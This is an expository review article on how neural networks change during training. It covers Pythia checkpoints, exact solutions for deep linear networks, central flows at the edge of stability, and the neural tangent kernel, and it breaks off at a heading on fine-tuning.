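# Mechanistic interpretability of learning dynamics: describing how neural networks change during training

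## Why a complete record of training does not explain it

Mechanistic interpretability of learning dynamics is the study of how a neural network's internal workings form during training. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers take a finished network apart to try to establish which components compute what. In the theory of learning dynamics, they treat training as a kind of motion from a random starting point to a working model, and look for the laws of that motion. Researchers combine the two to ask why training produced the mechanisms it did, and whether anyone could have predicted or changed the result.

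The final weights alone can be a poor guide to which parts of a network are useful, because a leftover from early training can look much like a working part. For example, some neurons in image classifiers respond to a single class of object, and these once looked like promising units for explaining how the classifiers work. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) recount in *Position* that researchers found such neurons damage performance, and that later work explained them as a leftover from early training.

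### The parts of training

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe a deep learning system by four components: an architecture, a dataset, a task and a learning rule. The architecture is a fixed sequence of simple operations that turns an input x into an output f(x; θ). The symbol θ stands for the weights, the adjustable numbers inside those operations, written as one long list. The dataset supplies the examples. The task fixes a loss L(θ), a number measuring how badly the network predicts its data, and the learning rule says how to change the weights so as to lower it. In its plainest form the rule is

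θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

where t counts the training steps. The term ∇L is the gradient, a vector with one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. Subtracting it moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and the learning rate η sets how far they move. Training starts from random weights, so two runs of the same recipe differ by their random seed, the number that fixes those starting values and usually the order of the data too. In practice each step uses the gradient on a batch, a small sample of the data. Large language models mostly train with refinements of the rule such as Adam, which rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients.

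An activation is any intermediate number a network computes while processing an input. Unlike weights, activations change from one input to the next. A neuron, or hidden unit, is a component that produces one activation. Most language models are transformers, which contain attention heads as well as neurons. At each position in a text, an attention head gathers information from earlier positions, using a learned rule to set how much it takes from each. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one point in training.

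Features and circuits are harder to define. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, usually taken to be a direction in its activations. A circuit is a set of connected components that carry out an identifiable computation. These are working definitions, and Simon and colleagues list a precise mathematical definition of a feature among the field's open problems.

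### A record with nothing missing

Researchers can record every weight, activation, gradient and loss value during training, and can repeat the run with one thing changed. Simon and colleagues conclude that the obstacle to a theory is "not opacity, but complexity". The equations of motion are known exactly, but the dynamics they generate are nonlinear, coupled and high-dimensional, and the data have a structure that nobody has managed to characterise simply. In an interview that the AI company Imbue published alongside the paper, Jamie Simon contrasts deep learning with theoretical neuroscience, where researchers can write down any number of models of the brain but can measure very little of it.

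Public models let us quantify the record of training. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released *Pythia*, a suite of 16 language models for studying training, with two models at each of eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion weights. One model of each size was trained on a large collection of English text, and the other on the same collection with near-duplicates removed. All models trained on the same version saw the same text in the same order. The release includes 154 checkpoints per model and a tool that reconstructs the exact batch used at each step.

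The one-billion-weight member of the family has 16 layers with 8 attention heads each. According to EleutherAI's *Pythia-1B* model card, it was trained for 143,000 steps of 2,097,152 tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 300 billion tokens in total. The public checkpoints are from step 0, steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and every thousandth step. A billion weights at 154 checkpoints make about 1.5 × 10^11 numbers. Saving the weights at all 143,000 steps would make about 1.4 × 10^14 numbers, or nearly 300 terabytes at two bytes each. Activations would take even more space, since the run produced about 10^16 of them, counting only the 2,048 numbers that each layer passes on for each token.

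A large laboratory could store all this and look up the value of any weight at any step, but hardly anyone has a question that this would answer. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) make a similar point. Fewer than a hundred lines of code, which researchers understand, can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, the network has millions of weights, and nobody can say how it tells a cat from a dog, even though every weight is available.

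### Why more storage does not help

The effect of each weight depends on the others. The smallest two-layer network has one input x, two weights a and b, and the output abx. In this example, it is trained on x = 1 with a target of 6, and the loss is half the squared error. A network with a = 2 and b = 1 outputs 2, as does a network with a = 4 and b = 0.5, and the two agree on every other input as well. But the gradient for each weight has the other weight as a factor, so the same training step changes the two networks differently. After one step with a learning rate of 0.01, the first network's output rises to about 2.20 and the second's to about 2.65. Knowing a without b is therefore not enough to work out what the network computes or how fast it will learn, and even knowing what it computes is not enough to work out how fast it will learn. The billion weights of Pythia-1B depend on each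 other in the same way.

Grouping the weights by neuron, attention head or layer does not solve this problem, because these components correspond poorly to the units of the network's computation. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) review evidence that single neurons and attention heads each respond to several unrelated kinds of input, and that some representations may span several layers.

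Different lists of weights can also describe the same function. If two neurons in the same layer are swapped, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes exactly the same function as before. The neurons in a layer of ten can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. The five-thousandth weight in one run therefore has no natural counterpart in another, and we learn very little by comparing two complete records entry by entry.

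In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested whether sorting the neurons into a common order would bring two runs together. They trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. At a chosen moment they copied the network, changed the weights of one copy, and trained both copies to the end on identical batches. They then measured the loss barrier between the two, which is roughly how far the loss rises along the straight line from one set of weights to the other. A small change to a single weight at the very start was enough to produce a large barrier. Changes made 0.5% of the way through training had much less effect, and past the halfway point only very large changes had any.

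Reordering the neurons to match did not lower the barriers. The activations of the two copies also differed, so the copies had probably learned different functions, though they performed about equally well. The matching algorithm may miss the best ordering, so this evidence is not conclusive. Even so, predicting the exact weights would require tracking every starting value, while predicting what the two copies still had in common, such as their accuracy, would not.

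The order of the data also matters, because the effect of a training example depends on the weights when the network sees it, and so on everything the network learned before. This complicates data attribution, the attempt to find the training examples responsible for a given behaviour. As Biderman and colleagues point out, some methods estimate what would happen if one reshuffled the data and trained again, while others hold the actual run fixed and estimate how much each example contributed to that particular model. Examples seen late have more influence, so the two approaches give different results, and published work often confuses them.

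The effect of a sequence's position in training on memorisation has been hard to detect, even with a complete record of training. In 2023 Biderman and colleagues tested whether position affects the chance that a Pythia model memorises a sequence, and found that it does not. Later studies with refined methods found that models do memorise late sequences more readily. Other work, which Biderman and colleagues cite in 2026, found that models absorb text most readily about 10 to 20% of the way into training, although they have more unused capacity before that. One possible reason is that a model very early in training has not learned enough about language to encode a sequence word for word.

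### Levels of description

If the full record is too detailed to explain training, a coarser description might work better. The usual precedent is the physics of gases, where a simple law relates pressure, volume and temperature without tracking individual molecules. In the Imbue interview, Simon observes that a gas becomes easier to describe with more molecules, because the averages become almost exact. He expects something similar of networks that are thousands of units wide, at least in certain respects.

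Lillicrap and Kording think the comparison with a gas may mislead. Gas molecules are interchangeable and have short memories. Brain cells, the case they had in mind, may each be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life, and the units of a trained network seem more like brain cells in this respect. Much of what a capable system learns is also miscellaneous fact about the world, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, which no formula will shorten. This is a strong objection to any short description meant to do what the network does, but a much weaker one to a description meant to forecast a single thing, such as when an ability will appear. Lillicrap and Kording themselves allow that lossy descriptions might have practical uses of that sort.

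Simon and colleagues sort the possible levels of description by analogy with the sciences. The counterpart of physics, which they call learning mechanics, seeks equations that predict quantities such as the loss, its curvature and the learning rate. It has made the most progress on idealised cases, including networks simple enough to solve exactly. It cannot by itself explain what a network's activations represent. Nobody can write down the function that separates photographs of dogs from photographs of cats, and no equation about average quantities will reveal that a direction in the activations stands for dogs.

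Mechanistic interpretability resembles biology in that it identifies a network's parts and describes their functions. For example, researchers can identify an induction head, an attention head that continues a repeated sequence by copying what followed last time. But their findings rest largely on human judgement, and they have few laws for calculating whether or when such a head will form.

The level of psychology covers a model's capabilities, personality and goals. These are what most people want to know about, and much of the work needs no access to the weights. Studying a model at this level can show that its behaviour changed between two checkpoints, but not what changed inside it.

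In the interview, Simon says the levels depend on one another unequally. He thinks it would be very difficult to explain thought from quantum physics alone, but impossible to explain why neurons fire without any atomic physics. For artificial neural networks, this dependence is so far mostly a hope. Interpretability researchers assume, for example, that features are directions in activation space and that each is active on only a few inputs. Simon and colleagues want a theory of training that shows when those assumptions hold.

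### What a reduced description has to do

A reduced description is a small set of quantities that can be computed from the network and used in place of the full list of weights to explain or predict training. To be useful, it must hold for more than one run and help someone predict or change what training does.

Finding a circuit in a neural network can be computationally hard even with full access to the weights. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied this problem in multi-layer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network. In one version, the task is to find at most u neurons that reproduce the network's output on a given input by themselves. This is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time as networks grow. It remains hard for shallow networks, and many related problems are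 also hard to approximate. These results concern the worst case, and the networks people train may be easier to analyze. Adolfi and colleagues also prove that some less demanding versions are feasible, such as finding a circuit that may include unnecessary neurons but contains one known neuron whose removal breaks it.

How many quantities an explanation of training can use depends on its purpose. A single number that rises before an ability appears is simple enough. A catalogue of thousands of features is much smaller than a list of a billion weights, but it is still too long for a person to keep in mind, so it usually needs a further summary.

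Public checkpoints have helped researchers test whether a description of training holds beyond one run. Tigges and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, searched for circuits in Pythia models of several sizes, at all 154 checkpoints. One task was to choose "are" over "is" after "The keys on the cabinet". Models of different sizes tended to acquire the abilities tested after the same number of tokens. The overall mechanisms stayed consistent, but the particular neurons involved fluctuated considerably. A claim about a mechanism is therefore more likely to hold beyond one run than a claim about a single neuron, such as neuron 347 in layer 8 (an example from Biderman and colleagues).

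Other evidence supports this. *PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 training runs to the original Pythia suite, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes, and reports that training is largely stable across these runs. Michaelov and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, found that a model's predictions first follow the frequencies of single words, then of pairs, then of triples. This sequence recurs across architectures and sizes. But size can matter. After about 65,000 steps, task accuracy in the original Pythia models with at least 2.8 billion weights began to track how often the relevant terms occurred in the training data. Smaller models largely lacked this effect, so a description fitted only to them would have missed it.

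That leaves prediction and control. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some practical goal with it. Biderman and colleagues set a similar standard for training, in three steps of increasing difficulty. Prediction means forecasting a property of the model from its training set-up before the run ends, and ideally before it begins. Intervention means noticing that a run is heading towards an undesirable result and redirecting it mid-run. Design means choosing the model's properties in advance and constructing a training procedure that reliably produces them.

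They regard these abilities as necessary but not sufficient signs of understanding, and existing successes support this view. Laboratories routinely forecast a model's final loss from its size and computing budget, using scaling laws fitted to earlier runs. In an intervention experiment from the Pythia project, Biderman and colleagues retrained models over the last 7% or 21% of training with most of the pronouns changed to feminine ones, and the models' measured gender bias fell on the benchmark they had targeted. Neither of these useful results required anyone to look inside the network.

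Methods for designing training to produce a chosen result are much less developed. Suppose someone wants an image generator to show women in each profession in the proportion that official labour statistics report. Setting the share of women in the training images to that proportion does not produce this result, and Biderman and colleagues know of no training method that does.

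## Networks whose training reduces to a few equations

For a few simple networks, theorists can describe the whole course of training with equations short enough to solve by hand. The standard example is the deep linear network, which has several layers of weights and no nonlinear operation between them. With two layers, its output for an input x is W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices. A single layer with weights W₂W₁ computes the same function, so the second layer adds nothing to what the network can represent. It does change how the network learns, because each layer's gradient depends on the other layer's weights.

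### Learning one mode at a time

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the two-layer case. They used squared error as the loss, computed each step from all the data, and took the learning rate to be so small that training becomes a continuous motion. The weights then obey

τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(M − W₂W₁C)

τ dW₂/dt = (M − W₂W₁C)W₁ᵀ

Here C holds the correlations among the inputs, M holds the correlations between the inputs and the target outputs, t is the number of passes through the data, and τ is one divided by the learning rate. Two datasets with the same C and M produce the same training run from the same starting weights.

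These equations are still hard to solve, because every weight affects the others. Saxe and colleagues therefore assumed whitened inputs, which are transformed to be uncorrelated and vary equally. This turns C into the identity matrix and leaves only M to analyze. The singular value decomposition splits M into a sum of parts called modes. Each mode pairs one pattern across the inputs with one pattern across the outputs, and a number s gives the strength of the correlation between them. In a table of animals and their properties, for example, one mode might pair the contrast between birds and fish with the contrast between wings and fins.

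In general the modes compete for the hidden neurons. But if the starting weights send each mode through its own direction in the hidden layer, at right angles to the others, the modes never interact. Each mode then needs only two numbers, the size p of its weights in the first layer and the size q of its weights in the second:

τ dp/dt = q(s − pq)

τ dq/dt = p(s − pq)

This is the two-weight network of the previous section, with s as the target. The difference p² − q² stays constant throughout training, so if p and q start out equal they remain equal. Their product a = pq measures how much of the mode the network has learned. By the product rule, τ da/dt = (p² + q²)(s − a), and setting p = q gives

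τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Growth is slow at first because a is small, and slow at the end because s − a is small, so a follows an S-shaped curve. A mode that starts at a₀ is half learned after a time (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1). With a₀ = 0.001, this takes about 1.04τ for the mode with s = 4 and about 3.45τ for the mode with s = 1. At a learning rate of 0.0005, those times are roughly 2,070 and 6,910 passes through the data.

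The table follows both modes in a single network. The loss is half the squared error, added over the two modes.

| Time | Learned strength, s = 4 | Learned strength, s = 1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 8.50 |
| 0.5τ | 0.054 | 0.003 | 8.28 |
| 1.0τ | 1.71 | 0.007 | 3.12 |
| 1.5τ | 3.90 | 0.020 | 0.49 |
| 2.0τ | 4.00 | 0.052 | 0.45 |
| 3.0τ | 4.00 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 4.0τ | 4.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 |

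The loss hardly moves for the first half unit of time, drops steeply, pauses just below 0.5 and then drops again. The network is still learning during the pause. The weaker mode grows about fiftyfold between the start and 2τ, but it starts so small that this growth barely affects the loss. Smaller starting weights make the pauses longer. With a₀ = 0.000001, the gap between the strong mode reaching 90% and the weak mode reaching 10% grows from about 1.0τ to about 3.6τ, while each mode still takes exactly as long to rise from 10% to 90%.

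Each plateau lies near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some direction. In this example the network starts near the saddle where it has learned neither mode, moves to the one where it has learned only the stronger mode, and ends at the minimum. Theorists call this kind of path saddle-to-saddle dynamics. A linear network has no bad local minima, so its loss eventually falls again after a long plateau.

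The stages appear only in networks with more than one layer. For a network with L layers of weights and equal starting sizes, Saxe and colleagues' equation becomes τ da/dt = L a^(2 − 2/L)(s − a). With L = 1 this is τ da/dt = s − a, and both modes are half learned at about 0.69τ, with no plateau. Simon and colleagues survey later work in which greater depth, smaller starting weights, noisier batches and an explicit penalty on large weights all strengthen the tendency to learn one component at a time. Nonlinear networks also often learn simple functions before complicated ones, but no equation this simple describes them.

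The derivation assumes a linear network, squared error, full-batch training with very small steps, whitened inputs, and starting weights that keep the modes separate and match in size across layers. To test how much the condition on starting weights matters, Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network from small random weights. They also trained a network with a tanh nonlinearity, which keeps each hidden activation between −1 and 1. The data were 32 items with 1,000 properties each, generated from a branching tree. Both networks roughly followed the predicted curves, with some delay. As they point out, the tanh network's agreement with the curves probably depends on the task. A tanh network is nearly linear while its weights are small, so the solution should become less accurate as they grow.

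The theory also predicts that a very deep linear network needs only slightly more training steps than a shallow one, provided that the modes start out separate and reasonably strong. The usual random starting weights do not meet this condition, and Saxe and colleagues found that with these weights, learning time on a collection of handwritten digits grew with depth. When they instead used random orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector they multiply, learning time no longer depended on depth. Within this narrow setting, researchers can therefore use the theory to change the outcome of training.

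### When a few quantities determine their own future

The equation for a mode works because the current value of a is enough to calculate how a will change next. A set of quantities is closed if their current values determine their rates of change, without further information about the weights.

A network's outputs are usually not closed, meaning that their current values don't determine how they change next. In the previous section, two networks with weights (2, 1) and (4, 0.5) both output 2, yet one training step raised the first to 2.20 and the second to 2.65. *Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces this kind of difference to a quantity K, called the learning operator. For a network with two weights p and q, K is p² + q², and the output changes at a rate of K times the remaining error. K is 5 for the first network and 16.25 for the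 second. Multiplying each by the error of 4 and the learning rate of 0.01 gives the observed rises of 0.20 and 0.65. With many training inputs, K becomes a matrix, which for ordinary gradient descent is the neural tangent kernel, the subject of the next section.

The general criterion compares all the weight settings that share the same values of the chosen quantities. If the quantities would change at the same rate in every one of those settings, they are closed. If two settings disagree, something is missing, and one can try adding it. In the two-weight network with a target of 6, adding K works:

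d(output)/dt = K(6 − output)

dK/dt = 4 × output × (6 − output)

These equations are closed, but they replace two weights with two numbers, so they do not reduce the number of variables. In the solution by Saxe and colleagues, setting p = q makes K equal to 2a, so a alone is enough. Wang and colleagues therefore require, in addition to closure, that the number of quantities stay small as the network grows wider and that the equations for those quantities approach a fixed form.

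They give one nonlinear network that meets these conditions exactly. It has a single input x and 240 hidden neurons, each with an input weight w, a bias b and an output weight v, for a total of 720 parameters. The neurons use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so each neuron contributes v(wx + b) when wx + b is positive and zero otherwise. The network's output is the average of the 240 contributions.

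The training set has three inputs, −1, 0 and 1. Each neuron is on for some of them and off for the others, and neurons with the same on-off pattern obey the same equations:

dv/dt = gw + hb

dw/dt = gv

db/dt = hv

The numbers g and h come from the errors on the inputs for which those neurons are on. Since g and h are the same for the whole group, the group averages of five quantities, vw, vb, v² + w², v² + b² and wb, change at rates that depend only on g, h and each other. For example, the average of vw changes at a rate of g times the average of v² + w² plus h times the average of wb. The averages of vw and vb also determine the outputs, and therefore the errors, g and h, so the equations can be solved without tracking individual neurons.

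The 240 neurons fell into three patterns, so 15 averages could replace the 720 weights. Wang and colleagues solved the equations separately for the averages and for the weights, and the two sets of predicted outputs differed by about 10⁻¹³. An approximation that held K at its starting value became steadily less accurate. They also varied the width from 60 to 1,920 neurons, with 36 random starts at each width. As the width increased, the outputs approached a single curve, with an error proportional to one over the square root of the width.

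The result holds only while no neuron switches on or off for any training input. None did during the short test run, but the averages could not have been used to predict a switch, because switching depends on individual neurons. More training inputs also allow more on/off patterns. If all 240 neurons had different patterns, five averages for each would make 1,200 numbers, more than the number of weights they were meant to replace.

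The 15 numbers give the outputs only at −1, 0 and 1. Describing the output at every input requires recording where each neuron bends the graph and how much the slope changes there. Wang and colleagues prove that for a broad family of these networks, any smooth and exact description of the whole function needs at least two numbers per neuron, which is two-thirds as many numbers as there are weights. They do not claim a similar closure for smooth activation functions such as GELU, which is common in transformers. For general networks, they offer a way to check a proposed set of quantities but no method for finding one.

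### Averaging out the oscillations

*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian et al., 2024) derives an approximate equation for ordinary nonlinear networks trained on the full batch. Such training is hard to describe because it oscillates at normal learning rates. Suppose the loss in some direction is ½Sr², where S is the curvature and r is the displacement from the bottom of the valley. The gradient is Sr, so a step of gradient descent with learning rate η replaces r with (1 − ηS)r. With η = 0.01 and S = 190, each step multiplies r by −0.9, so the weights jump from one side of the valley to the other while settling toward the bottom. With S = 210, the factor is −1.1, and the jumps grow more than a hundredfold in 50 steps. The jumps grow whenever S exceeds 2/η, which is 200 here.

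The sharpness of the loss is its largest curvature at the current weights. During training, the sharpness usually rises to 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then hovers around that value, a regime known as the edge of stability. Cohen and colleagues show a typical case, a vision transformer trained on a subset of CIFAR-10 with η = 0.01. Its sharpness reached 2/η = 200 at about step 2,900. The weights began to oscillate with growing amplitude, and the loss went up. Then the sharpness fell below 200 without any intervention, and the oscillation died down. Similar cycles followed for the rest of training, while the loss fell over the long run.

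*Rod Flow* (2026) tests its equations on a loss with only two weights, √(1 + p²q²), which shows where the correction comes from. The loss is at its minimum whenever q = 0, and the sharpness there is p², the curvature in the q direction. With η = 0.2, the boundary is 10, and at a starting value of p = 3.3 the sharpness is 10.89. A tiny displacement in q then changes sign at each step and grows by about 18%. When q is not zero, the loss also has a slope of roughly pq² in the p direction. This slope has the same sign whether q is positive or negative, so every step moves p towards zero. Once p falls below about 3.16, the sharpness is below 10 and the oscillation shrinks.

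The same thing happens in a general network. Let w̄ be the average position of the weights, and let r be their displacement from it along the direction of greatest curvature, u. Expanding the loss to third order gives the gradient at the actual position as

∇L(w̄) + rSu + ½r²∇S(w̄)

plus smaller terms. The middle term produces the oscillation, and it averages to zero because r keeps changing sign. The last term does not average out, since r² is never negative. It makes each step of gradient descent on the loss also a small step of gradient descent on the sharpness. Traditional analyses stop at second order and therefore miss this term. Damian and co-workers had identified its role in earlier work on the case where one direction oscillates.

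Averaging over the oscillation gives the central flow:

dw/dt = −η[∇L + ½σ²∇S]

where t counts steps and σ² is the average of r². Measuring time in units of 1/η steps removes the factor η and leaves dw/dt = −[∇L + ½σ²∇S]. To find σ², Cohen and colleagues used the observation that the sharpness stops rising at 2/η. Only one value of σ² makes the sharpness stay constant:

σ² = 2⟨∇S, −∇L⟩ / ‖∇S‖²

The angle brackets denote an inner product. For example, if −∇L is (3, 1) and ∇S is (2, 0), then σ² = 3 and the weights move in the direction (0, 1), because the sharpness term cancels the part of the motion that would have raised the sharpness. When the sharpness is below 2/η, or moving along −∇L would already lower it, σ² is zero and the weights follow −∇L. When several directions oscillate at once, a matrix of variances and covariances replaces σ², and similar conditions determine it.

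The central flow is closed and contains no fitted constants, but it has as many variables as the network has weights. It leaves out the oscillation, and that alone makes training much easier to analyse. For instance, the loss along the central flow always falls, even when the recorded loss goes up and down. The equation also separates two effects of the learning rate η that are hard to tell apart in an actual run. A larger η moves the weights faster and confines them to a region with lower sharpness.

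Cohen and colleagues compared the flow with real training runs on six architectures: three image networks trained on a subset of CIFAR-10, and three sequence networks, including a transformer, trained on a synthetic sorting task. The real weights generally stayed close to the flow, and were much closer to it than to plain gradient flow. The flow also predicted the smoothed loss curve and the size of the oscillations. In one stretch of training with three oscillating directions, it correctly predicted the variance in each, although the individual jumps looked erratic. These results are strong evidence for the flow because it started from the same weights as the real run and received no corrections afterwards.

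They derived similar flows for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, and used them to study why it trains quickly. When they removed the curvature term from the RMSProp flow, the weights drifted into sharper regions, where the optimiser takes smaller steps, and the loss fell more slowly. So RMSProp adapts to the curvature it meets and also steers the weights towards regions where it can take larger steps.

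The approximation worsens as the learning rate increases, and at very high rates real training sometimes diverges when the flow does not. Large spikes and non-smooth components such as ReLU also cause errors, and the match is often poorer for cross-entropy, the loss used for language models, than for squared error. Running the flow requires third derivatives of the loss and is practical only for small networks. If the only goal is to learn how a run turns out, training the network is a better choice than running the flow.

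The original derivation was also informal. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) proves convergence to the central flow, assuming that the loss forms a sharp valley. *Edge Flow* (2026) keeps more detail than the central flow by giving the size of the oscillation its own differential equation, so that the size lags behind the sharpness. As a result, the sharpness overshoots 2/η and swings back, as it does in real training, whereas the central flow holds it at exactly 2/η. Both models tracked the training of a convolutional network well, and they stayed closer to each other than to the real weights. The extra equation is therefore useful for studying how the oscillation starts, but it seems to have little effect on where training ends up.

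### Training on small batches

Almost all large models train on small random batches, and no one has yet found a central flow for that case. With random batches, the sharpness settles below 2/η, and it settles lower for smaller batches. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) proposes a mechanism for this gap and derives a formula for its size. It also reports that Andreyev and Beneventano had earlier found a different quantity that does settle at 2/η, which they called batch sharpness. Batch sharpness is the curvature of the loss on a single batch, measured along that batch's gradient and averaged over batches.

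With momentum, each step carries over a fraction β of the previous one. In *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026) found that batch sharpness settles at 2(1 − β)/η for small batches and at 2(1 + β)/η for large ones. With β = 0.9 and a learning rate η of 0.01, these values are 20 and 380. The same β and η can therefore favour flatter regions when batches are small and sharper regions when they are large.

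These results describe where one number settles but do not give the path of the weights. Cohen and colleagues doubt whether a deterministic equation for that path exists when the batches are random. An equation for the loss curve or the network's predictions might still be possible.

### Whether large networks allow a compact theory

These results may have no equivalent for large language models. Such a model has learned an enormous number of unrelated facts, and Lillicrap and Kording argued that no formula will shorten a description of them. Wang and colleagues proved a two-thirds bound that illustrates the same problem on a small scale. Even a network with one input and one output can have so many independent bends that an exact account of its behaviour is nearly as long as its list of weights.

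Complexity theory provides a further argument. As the previous section explained, finding a circuit can be computationally hard even with full access to the weights. Adolfi and van Rooij, in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, prove that it can remain hard even when researchers can experiment on the network. In practice, too, methods are limited. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, reports that most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token, and that behaviour spread over many tokens is still difficult to analyse.

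However, the proofs are about searching for circuits inside a given network, and they don't settle whether simple laws govern quantities such as the loss or the sharpness. Cohen and colleagues predicted a loss curve without identifying any circuits. They also found that when several directions oscillate, the exact motion is often chaotic but its variances are predictable, so chaotic motion can still have a simple average. The complexity results are a more serious obstacle to extending such equations to explain particular mechanisms.

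Simon and colleagues answer the general objection mainly by pointing to regularities already found in large models. For example, the scaling laws that laboratories use to forecast the final loss are simple power laws in computation, data and network size. Theorists have also shown how to scale starting weights and learning rates with width, so that engineers can tune a narrow model and use nearly the same settings for a wide one. Neither result is a theory of the whole model, and researchers still cannot derive the exponents of the power laws in realistic settings. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that existing theory often cannot predict when a network will generalise or remain reliable.

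Another reply appeals to the history of biology. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) argues that cells and brains must once have seemed irreducibly complex, but that scientists built whole disciplines around them and now understand them well enough to intervene. This comparison supports the study of individual mechanisms more than the idea of a compact theory, since much of what biologists know consists of long catalogues of parts and their functions.

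Even a complete set of such equations would not explain what a network's activations represent, a limit already noted for learning mechanics in general. In a deep linear network, s is the strength of a correlation, and someone has to look at the patterns it connects to see that they separate birds from fish. The central flow is even more abstract because it treats the loss as a black box. Cohen and colleagues used the same equation for a transformer that sorts numbers and a network that classifies photographs. The equation predicts how the sharpness of the transformer's loss will change, but not which layers are responsible or when the transformer learned to sort.

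## How a training step on one example changes other predictions

A training step on one example also changes a network's predictions on other examples, because every prediction depends on the same weights. The neural tangent kernel, the learning operator K from the previous section, gives the size of this effect for each pair of examples. Researchers use it to explain some odd results of fine-tuning and to trace a model's behaviour back to its training data.

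### The first-order rule

Take a network with a single output f(x), and a training step on an example x′ with loss ℓ. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is the product of two factors. One is ∂ℓ/∂f(x′), the rate at which the loss changes with the output. The other is ∇f(x′), a vector giving the rate at which the output changes with each weight. The step therefore changes the weights by

Δθ = −η (∂ℓ/∂f(x′)) ∇f(x′)

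A small change in the weights changes the output on another input x by about ∇f(x) · Δθ. Substituting gives

Δf(x) ≈ −η K(x, x′) ∂ℓ/∂f(x′)

where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′) is the neural tangent kernel. It is positive if the weight changes that raise one output also raise the other, negative if they lower it, and zero if the two gradients are at right angles.

In a linear model the output is a weighted sum of the input's features, so ∇f(x) is the feature vector. Consider three inputs with feature vectors (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), and a training step on the first. The loss is ½(f − y)², where y is the target, so ∂ℓ/∂f is the error f − y. Suppose this error is −1, so the prediction is too low by 1. The kernel values between the first input and each of the three are 1, 0.8 and 0, so with η = 0.1 the predictions rise by 0.1, 0.08 and 0. The rise of 0.08 improves the second prediction if it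 was also too low and makes it worse if it was too high.

The rule is exact for a linear model but approximate for other networks, where K changes as the weights change. In the two-weight network from the previous sections, with a = 2, b = 1 and a target of 6, K is a² + b² = 5, so the rule gives a rise of 0.20 for η = 0.01. The actual rise is 0.2032, and the step raises K to 5.33. If training continues in very small steps, K is about 12.4 by the time the output reaches 6, so using the starting value throughout would badly underestimate how fast the network learns.

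### Lazy training and feature learning

If K did not change, the current outputs on the training set would determine how those outputs change next, so they would be closed in the sense of the previous section. With squared error, the errors would split into independent components, each shrinking exponentially at its own rate. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that K stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide layers, provided that the weights are scaled suitably. In that limit, K depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the starting weights. Each hidden activation barely changes, but there are so many that their small changes add up to a large change in the output. *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025) lists further assumptions behind the result, including an infinitesimal learning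 rate.

Theorists call this regime lazy training. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that it depends more on the scale of the output than on the number of weights. Even the two-weight network can be lazy if its output is 100(ab − 2) instead of ab, so that it starts at 0, and the target is 4. The output still has to rise by 4, but ab only has to grow from 2 to 2.04. During training, a² + b² goes from 5 to about 5.06, so the kernel changes by little more than 1%.

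For squared error, Chizat and colleagues give a criterion that predicts from the starting weights whether training will be lazy. They multiply the initial error by the size of the output's second derivatives and divide by the square of the size of its first derivatives. Training is lazy if the result is much less than 1. For the original two-weight network, the result is 4 × 1/5 = 0.8. Multiplying the output by 100 while keeping the initial error at 4 reduces the result to 0.008.

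A lazy network behaves like the linear model

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

where θ₀ is the list of starting weights. The features of this model are the gradients at the start of training, which come from random weights. Training decides how much of each to use, but it cannot make new ones. In the other regime, feature learning, the gradients change substantially, and hidden neurons can come to respond to properties of the input that the random network did not single out. Simon and colleagues call this rich learning. Circuits need it, since a lazy network's attention heads would end training doing almost what they did at random initialisation.

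Chizat and colleagues illustrated the difference with a two-layer ReLU network trained on data from a network with three hidden neurons. Starting from small weights, the trained network recovered the directions of those three neurons. Starting from large weights, it fitted the training data almost perfectly while its neurons hardly moved. In a 100-dimensional version, the error on new data grew with the size of the starting weights. They also found that convolutional image classifiers lost accuracy when forced into the lazy regime, and did no better than some classical linear methods. A fixed kernel therefore does not describe well how these networks learn from scratch.

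Fine-tuning is a more promising case, because the network starts with features from its earlier training and usually changes less.

### Predicting the effects of fine-tuning

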